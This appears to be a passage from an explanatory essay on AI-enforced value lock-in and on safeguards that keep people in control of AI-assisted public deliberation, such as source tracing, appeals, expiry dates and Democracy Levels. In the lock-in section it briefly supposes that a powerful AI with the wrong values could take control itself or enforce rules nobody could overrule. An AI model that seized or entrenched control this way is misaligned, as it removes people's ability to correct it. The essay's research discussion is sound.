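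He also thinks the process could start before the technology is ready. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power shrinks quickly enough. If each extension has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 35%, and the government will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each time, the chance of never losing power is about 81%.

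MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path dependence" to "lock-in", because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, and rulers might be free to change their values but never do so. Path dependence is persistent when an event that could have gone differently has predictable effects for about as long as civilisation lasts. For instance, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after AGI, its government might change greatly over the centuries, yet the long-term future could still depend on which country it was. Persistent path dependence is broader than value lock-in, so evidence for it doesn't show that anyone's values will become permanent.

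### What could break the lock

Such an institution would have to be extremely stable. If it had a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk of collapse would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million.

Errors are the most immediate threat to any attempt to fix values. As Finnveden's group acknowledges, nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen set of values. But a failed attempt might not leave people free, because a powerful AI with the wrong values could take control itself. Taking a majority vote among copies of a system also protects only against errors that occur independently. If every copy has the same design flaw, they will all fail in the same way and the vote won't reveal the error.

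Value drift would be harder to prevent than damage to data. An AGI has to keep learning to govern, and if its values are closely connected to its other knowledge, as they seem to be in people, learning may change them. A copy stored unaltered for a thousand years would know nothing of that period, so someone would have to brief it before consulting it, and the briefing could determine its answer. The institution could brief several copies differently and have them debate. As a last resort, it could forbid any inquiry that might change its values, or even halt technological progress, though this might leave it unable to survive some later danger.

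The strongest objection is probably that rival powers might not agree to set up the institution. The claim about millions of years assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to it, and Finnveden and his co-authors consider reaching that agreement a larger obstacle than the cost. They reply that rivals could jointly build AI that enforces a compromise between them. MacAskill adds that if defence became much easier than attack, each power could hold its own territory indefinitely. The world would then keep several sets of values, but people within each territory might still be unable to revise theirs.

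Finnveden's group thinks a well-prepared AI civilisation could survive asteroids and volcanic eruptions by storing copies in many places and using energy sources that don't need sunlight. They consider an encounter with aliens the most likely way for an otherwise permanent order to end.

Early choices may also not matter in the long run. History has changed constantly, so the effects of any decision might fade. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. This comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it doesn't show that societies have stable states to settle into. Early choices might also matter less if careful moral reflection led most societies to similar values wherever they started. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this, and note that only institutions that refused to do some kinds of philosophy could then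 keep different values.

Even supporters have found parts of the argument weak. *weak point in most important century lock in* calls lock-in one of the weakest points in a series of essays that relied on it, and describes the original treatment as "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is more confident, and thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have such lasting effects. His case depends on AGI arriving this century and enormously speeding up technological progress.

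### From shared beliefs to permanent values

Belief lock-in and value lock-in have almost opposite mechanisms, so the first should not be seen as an early stage of the second. Belief lock-in needs an AI that keeps learning from its users. If the AI never learns from them, λ₁ = 0 in the equations and the loop cannot start. Value lock-in needs an AI that preserves the original values whatever people later say to it.

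Several things would have to happen before a shared belief became a fixed value, and chatbots that repeat the belief cause none of them. Suppose the care-home city's residents and their chatbots have convinced one another that distance from family is harmless. Residents would first have to come to regard closeness to family as unimportant in itself, whether or not distance does harm. The council would then have to write that value into its rules and hand enforcement to software that nobody could overrule. Finally, something would have to stop later residents, courts and national governments from changing the rules.

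Belief lock-in could make it easier to fix a society's current values permanently, because people who have stopped hearing objections to those values are less likely to resist such a proposal. Even a temporary narrowing of opinion could have permanent effects if a society wrote its AI-enforced constitution during that period. Gradual disempowerment could also leave people who later had doubts with too little influence to act on them.

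However, values could become locked in even if beliefs did not. A ruler with machines that obeyed him could impose one set of values on people who still disagreed with him and with each other. Keeping public debate varied would do little to stop such a ruler, and a chatbot could still give everyone the same argument even if automated armies and police were limited.

### Why some values might deserve protection

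Leaving everything open to change also has risks. If a simple majority can change every rule, it can abolish minority rights or even elections, and people may never get them back. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a society might want to secure some basic human rights for a very long time. They add that some stability may be needed to stop a later government from locking in worse values. MacAskill observes that leaving one's values unprotected could even seem reckless, since a fascist regime might take over.

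But as MacAskill points out, a fascist could use the same argument to protect fascism from democracy. The argument gives everyone a reason to fix their own values first, so it can't establish whose values should be fixed. People who are sure they are right would also be the most eager to act on the argument, and they may be the least suited to do so.

One answer is to protect the means of changing everything else. Finnveden's group suggests that it might be good for an institution to change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. In the care-home city, this could mean that no council may abolish elections, punish criticism or take away the right to appeal to a person, while the ranking of applicants can be revised every year. These protections aren't neutral, since a resident who thinks that religious leaders should settle moral questions would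 reject a permanent commitment to voting. But they let her keep arguing for her view, which a permanent ranking of values would not.

Somebody also has to interpret whatever is fixed. MacAskill suggests that America's founders may have secured some of their liberal values for a very long time, because the constitution has preserved them for more than two centuries in "modified but recognisable form". The modifications were essential, since the original document protected slavery. An AGI that enforced the constitution as the founders understood it in 1789 would have preserved slavery along with the liberal values, and the 1865 amendment abolishing slavery might never have taken effect.

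## Designs and rules that keep people in control and disagreement visible

A society can permanently protect elections and free speech and still lose control of particular decisions, because people can't correct a decision they don't understand or can't reopen. Researchers and governments have proposed safeguards for each part of human control and for preserving disagreement, but many of the technical ones are still only proposals. The best evidence comes from one small experiment with people who lost a vote, and from public trials described mainly by the people who ran them.

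### Tracing a summary to its sources

Suppose the AI mediator in the care-home city writes that applicants in the greatest medical need should go first, but that couples should not have to separate. To check that statement, residents need to know whose opinions led to each part.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes linking every clause of such a statement to the contributions behind it. Software first looks for contributions that resemble the clause in meaning. A similar contribution may not be the source, since the model might have produced the clause about couples without drawing on any contribution. The software therefore removes a likely source, has the model write the statement again, and checks whether the clause disappears. A resident could also look up what her own contribution influenced.

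Participants can challenge clauses that misrepresent them. Each person gets three challenges per round, so that nobody can flood the process, but people in small clusters of opinion get more. One suggested formula is 3 + 2 × (1 − p), where p is the cluster's share of participants. Someone in a cluster with 10% of participants would get 4.8 challenges, presumably rounded to five. People must ratify the final text and can veto it.

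Nobody has tested this design as a whole. One likely problem is that a language model words things differently each time, so a clause may disappear by chance. The software would have to repeat each removal many times, which is practical only for a few likely sources per clause. A clause can also distort a real source, for instance by dropping the word "usually".

California tried simpler checks when it asked its employees in 2025 how to make government more efficient. It received 2,477 comments from 1,469 of them. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* explains that the office planned to have a model extract every proposed solution and count the most popular. The comments were too long and layered for a reliable count, so the office dropped the ranking. Researchers sorted a random sample by hand and drew up categories,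 which a model then applied to the rest. The model sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to a comment it couldn't place. Staff looked for overused labels, improved the model's instructions and labelled the remaining hard cases themselves.

The office is describing its own work and gives no error rate, but its account is more believable because it includes the failures. The office also showed readers the labelled comments, so they can check what people wrote under each theme. After the office gave up the ranking, somebody still had to choose among more than 2,600 ideas. Thai, Vang and Yan describe a framework that state employees made to help the office choose in *Turning Engaged California ideas into future state projects*.

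### Helping people accept a result they voted against

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result as legitimate "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether people accept a result more readily when they can hear from those behind it.

The experiment had 181 participants in the United States. About half first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. A language model used the transcripts to predict how strongly each interviewee would support three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Its predictions matched their survey answers 82% of the time.

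All the participants then voted on the proposals. About half of them, some interviewed and some not, also saw a map that placed each interviewee by predicted support. They could click on a person to hear recordings from the interview, and the software prompted them to explore three people, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. Finally, everyone learned that the vote had gone against them.

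| Outcome | Effect of the map, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Actual support for the policies | 0.10 | 0.32 |

An effect of 0.71 would lift an average person to about the 76th percentile for trust. The map seems to have helped people accept a loss without persuading them that the other side was right, which is what a pluralist would want. But the evidence that they would comply is weaker, and nobody was required to comply with anything.

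These effects are for people who had not given an interview. Among those who had, the effect on trust was 0.53 smaller, or only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted more badly to losing. The difference may also come from recruitment, because the researchers recruited the people without interviews separately. If giving an interview does reduce the effect, trust would probably rise less in the care-home city, where many of the people looking at the map would have contributed to it.

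The votes were also fake. To make everyone lose, the researchers showed each participant interviewees who mostly opposed that participant's view on raising the minimum wage. Some participants correctly suspected that the percentages weren't real, and one felt reassured after hearing their own recording on the map. The recordings were genuine, but the selection was not representative, and an official could mislead people in the same way. A city that used such a map would need outsiders to check how it chose the people on display.

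The comparison group saw little more than the result, so a short written explanation might have worked just as well. The experiment can't show which part of the map helped.

### How much power participants have

People who understand a decision may still lack the power to change it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents Democracy Levels, a framework for grading how much power an authority has handed over to a democratic process. It borrows its format from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The table applies the framework to a residents' panel in the care-home city.

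| Level | What the panel can do |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the council writes the ranking rule alone |
| L1 | Make recommendations, which the council interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Write a complete rule, which takes effect unless the council amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Write a rule that the council can't veto, provided it is lawful and feasible |
| L4 | Do the same, and meet automatically under set conditions, such as when the waiting list passes 300 |
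| L5 | Share, with other democratic bodies, control over when and how such panels meet |

An organisation can be at different levels for different kinds of decisions. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, place the company's Oversight Board, which reviews its content moderation, at L4 for individual posts because the board regularly makes decisions that bind the company. They place it at L1 for broader policy, where it can only advise. The board was not designed to represent the public, so a high level does not by itself make a process democratic.

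For this reason, the framework also includes questions about quality, such as whether participants are representative and well informed, and whether the authority can legally bind itself. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels too early can commit everyone to a bad decision. In their partial assessment of the Habermas Machine, for example, they note that it doesn't inform participants about the issue. A council using it should inform participants some other way before making its text binding.

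### Testing whether software responds to people

A panel may have formal power over a rule while the software that applies it responds badly to what people ask for. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose a way to test this. They treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome. Given a request X and the preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n people, the system f returns an outcome Y:

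f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

Researchers can then check the system against axioms, which are properties that a good voting rule should have. The participation axiom holds that stating your preferences must never get you a worse outcome than staying silent. For every person i,

f(everyone's preferences) ⪰ᵢ f(everyone's preferences except i's),

where ⪰ᵢ means that person i likes the first outcome at least as much as the second.

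Suppose the city's software assigns vacant places and is designed to fill them quickly. One home is 3 km from an applicant's daughter and another is 40 km away. If the applicant states no preference, she gets the nearer home by default. If she writes that she would love to be near her daughter but could manage anywhere, the software sends her to the distant home, because the next applicant would refuse it. Both places fill, but the applicant is worse off for having answered honestly, which violates the axiom.

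An auditor could run 200 such cases with and without each applicant's preferences. If 12 applicants did worse by stating theirs, the violation rate would be 6%. The auditor would have to repeat each case because AI systems often give varying answers. The rate would also depend on the cases chosen. Bachmann and colleagues have not yet tested any system this way.

A system that ignores everyone would pass this test, because speaking up would never make a difference. A second axiom, unanimity, helps catch such a system. It forbids choosing an outcome when everyone prefers the same available alternative. The auditor could have every simulated resident ask for the same feasible scheme and check whether the software chooses it.

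### What happened in Los Angeles and Camden

Engaged California is a state programme for online public deliberation, and its first subject was recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. By July, nearly 8,000 people had signed up, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports that the programme invited more than 3,000 residents, and that experts used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options. Participants then discussed the options and cast 3,977 votes. Burying power lines had the most support, at 92%. The next four options, with between 82% and 87%, were better water systems for firefighting, emergency communications, a directory of financial help and dedicated permit staff.

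These percentages come from fewer people than signed up. Just over 900 people took part, and the 19 options received 3,977 votes, an average of about 209 per option. Participants also chose to join, so they may not be typical of survivors. The published descriptions of the five winning options mention their benefits but not their costs, which makes broad agreement less surprising.

In *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, the California Office of Data and Innovation promised only that the plan would "inform and guide" officials. The government then published a list of actions under each priority, including faster permits, mortgage relief and reviews of emergency alerts. In the Los Angeles Times, Jeffery Marino and Micah Weinberg write that the plan is now "visibly shaping decisions", citing the burial of power lines as their first example. But Governor Newsom had signed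 an order in March 2025 to speed up that work, before residents voted on the options, so the vote can't have caused the order, though it may have strengthened the case for the work.

Nearly everything known about the trial comes from its organisers. Marino runs the office responsible for it, and Weinberg helped to design it. They say that outside scholars evaluate each round. In the more critical *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (2025), Weinberg calls for more representative recruitment, deeper discussion of difficult trade-offs, help with participants' costs and independent evaluation. The programme's latest round concerns AI and jobs. Its questionnaire closed on 2 July 2026, and small-group discussions followed (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). The round again aims to find actions for the government to "consider" (California Governor's Office, *Governor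 Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026), so the programme remains at L1.

The Waves trial in Camden also involved fewer people as the decisions became more specific, from more than 1,200 residents at the start to the thirty who drafted the final expectations. After the silences and the rushed ranking on the Waves platform, the council returned to ordinary video calls for the drafting, which took 360 hours of residents' time. This account also comes from the organisers, Demos and the council, but they had little reason to invent these problems. The most useful lesson may be that councils should be able to drop a tool halfway through, which is easier when no contract or timetable depends on it.

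### Appeals and expiry dates

A right of appeal to a human can correct one person's case without ending the rule behind it. In the Robodebt case, appeals cancelled individual debts for years while the scheme continued. Like a manager's review, an appeal works best when the reviewer looks at information the software didn't have. California's new workplace law doesn't require this.

Suppose 48 of the 320 care-home applicants appeal, and each appeal takes four hours. That is 192 hours of work, or about five weeks for one official. Delay may be a bigger problem than staff time. If an appeal succeeds after all 200 places have gone, the city can't give that applicant a place without taking one from somebody else. It could hold five places back for successful appeals, but those beds would stay empty while other people waited.

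An expiry date ends the rule itself unless somebody renews it. Ovadya and colleagues mention a democratic process whose authority would last for two years, or until a condition is met, such as an AI model passing a benchmark. The city could set similar limits on its ranking rule and its software contract. The rule's supporters would then have to win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to end it. If the council splits 25–25 and nobody has a casting vote, an ordinary rule stays because the motion to repeal it fails, while an expiring rule ends because the motion to renew it fails.

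Councils may renew rules without reviewing them, especially if their staff have forgotten how to do the work without the software. Expiry can also remove protections, so a city that puts an end date on its ranking formula should not put one on the right to appeal. These are arguments about incentives, since Ovadya and colleagues offer the idea as an illustration and don't test it.

### Keeping disagreement on the record

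A single group statement can hide the views of people who reject it. One remedy is to select statements proportionally, as in generative social choice. Zaghouani proposes another, which requires every draft to include at least one minority criticism and a "tension" line that names an unresolved conflict of values. In the city, the line might read: "We disagree about whether a long wait should ever outweigh medical need."

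The software would score drafts on how much people endorse them, how well they cover the main clusters and minority views, and how much important criticism they leave out. Suppose draft A scores 0.9 for endorsement and 0.6 for omitted criticism, draft B scores 0.8 and 0.1, and the two are otherwise equal. B ranks higher only if the weight on omitted criticism is more than a fifth of the weight on endorsement. Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants to agree beforehand on a written range for each weight.

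The map experiment gives some support for making disagreement visible. People who saw the map thought other participants were more rational and worthy of respect, but weren't significantly more willing to talk to them. The experiment also shows that displaying views fairly is difficult, because featuring one person each with low, medium and high support gives a view held by 5% of people as much prominence as one held by 80%. Publishing the size of each group beside its statement would help, though a small group may still be right.

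A council could also have several models summarise the same responses separately and publish the differences. This would catch some omissions, but models tend to miss the same things. If five models each missed half of the rare arguments independently, only about 3% would be missed by all five. In Kim and colleagues' study, 32% of the arguments that only one human writer had made were missed by all five models.

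Having the models debate one another is probably not worthwhile. Zaghouani cites a benchmark in which selecting the best of several answers beat the best multi-model deliberation method by a factor of six, with less computation. The benchmark didn't test how well models represent people, so it provides little evidence about which summary is fairest to minorities, and residents would still have to judge that.

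### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Time and money | Effect on decisiveness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing clauses to sources | Repeated rewriting by the model, and staff to answer challenges | Slows every round | Full design untested; simpler checks caught errors in California |
| Showing the interviews | 45 minutes per interviewee, plus privacy protection | Little delay | One experiment with fake votes |
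| Minority statements | Cheap to publish | The council can no longer claim a simple consensus | Indirect, from the same experiment |
| Several models | A fee for each model, and people to compare the results | Summaries may conflict | Five models found more together than one, but shared many gaps |
| Appeal to a human | Staff time, and places held in reserve | Results stay provisional for longer | Corrects individual cases, but did not stop Robodebt |
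| Expiry dates | A new review or consultation each time | A deadlocked council can lose a good rule | Theoretical |

A city with little money should probably start with appeals and minority statements, because they don't depend on unproven technology and are useful even if nobody trusts the software. Tracing is more worthwhile the more power a text has, because a misleading sentence does more harm in a binding rule than in a report officials may ignore.

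### Participation without power

Critics object that a consultation that can't change a decision only makes the decision look legitimate. It can even weaken opposition, they argue, because officials can answer a protest by saying they have already listened. Oleart and Palomo Hernández think deliberative technology also turns political conflicts into technical problems.

The evidence partly supports this objection. Fulay's participants trusted the results more after seeing the map, although the researchers had decided those results in advance. The organisers in California presented work that was already under way as an example of the public's influence. A government that wants approval more than advice could copy both practices.

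Advisory processes can still be useful, since they may bring officials facts they lacked or put a neglected problem on the agenda. A good reason not to give every panel binding power is that an elected council has a mandate that thirty residents or 900 volunteers do not. If a self-selected group could impose its rule on everyone else, most of the city would have less control than before.

The council can at least be honest about how much power it is offering. Weinberg suggests that recommendations could form the basis of legislation, and that organisers should make this clear from the start. The care-home city could go further by publishing its existing plans before the consultation begins, then promising to accept each recommendation or explain its refusal within, say, 60 days. Officials would lose some freedom and have much more to write, but residents could see whether they had accepted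 only what they already planned to do.
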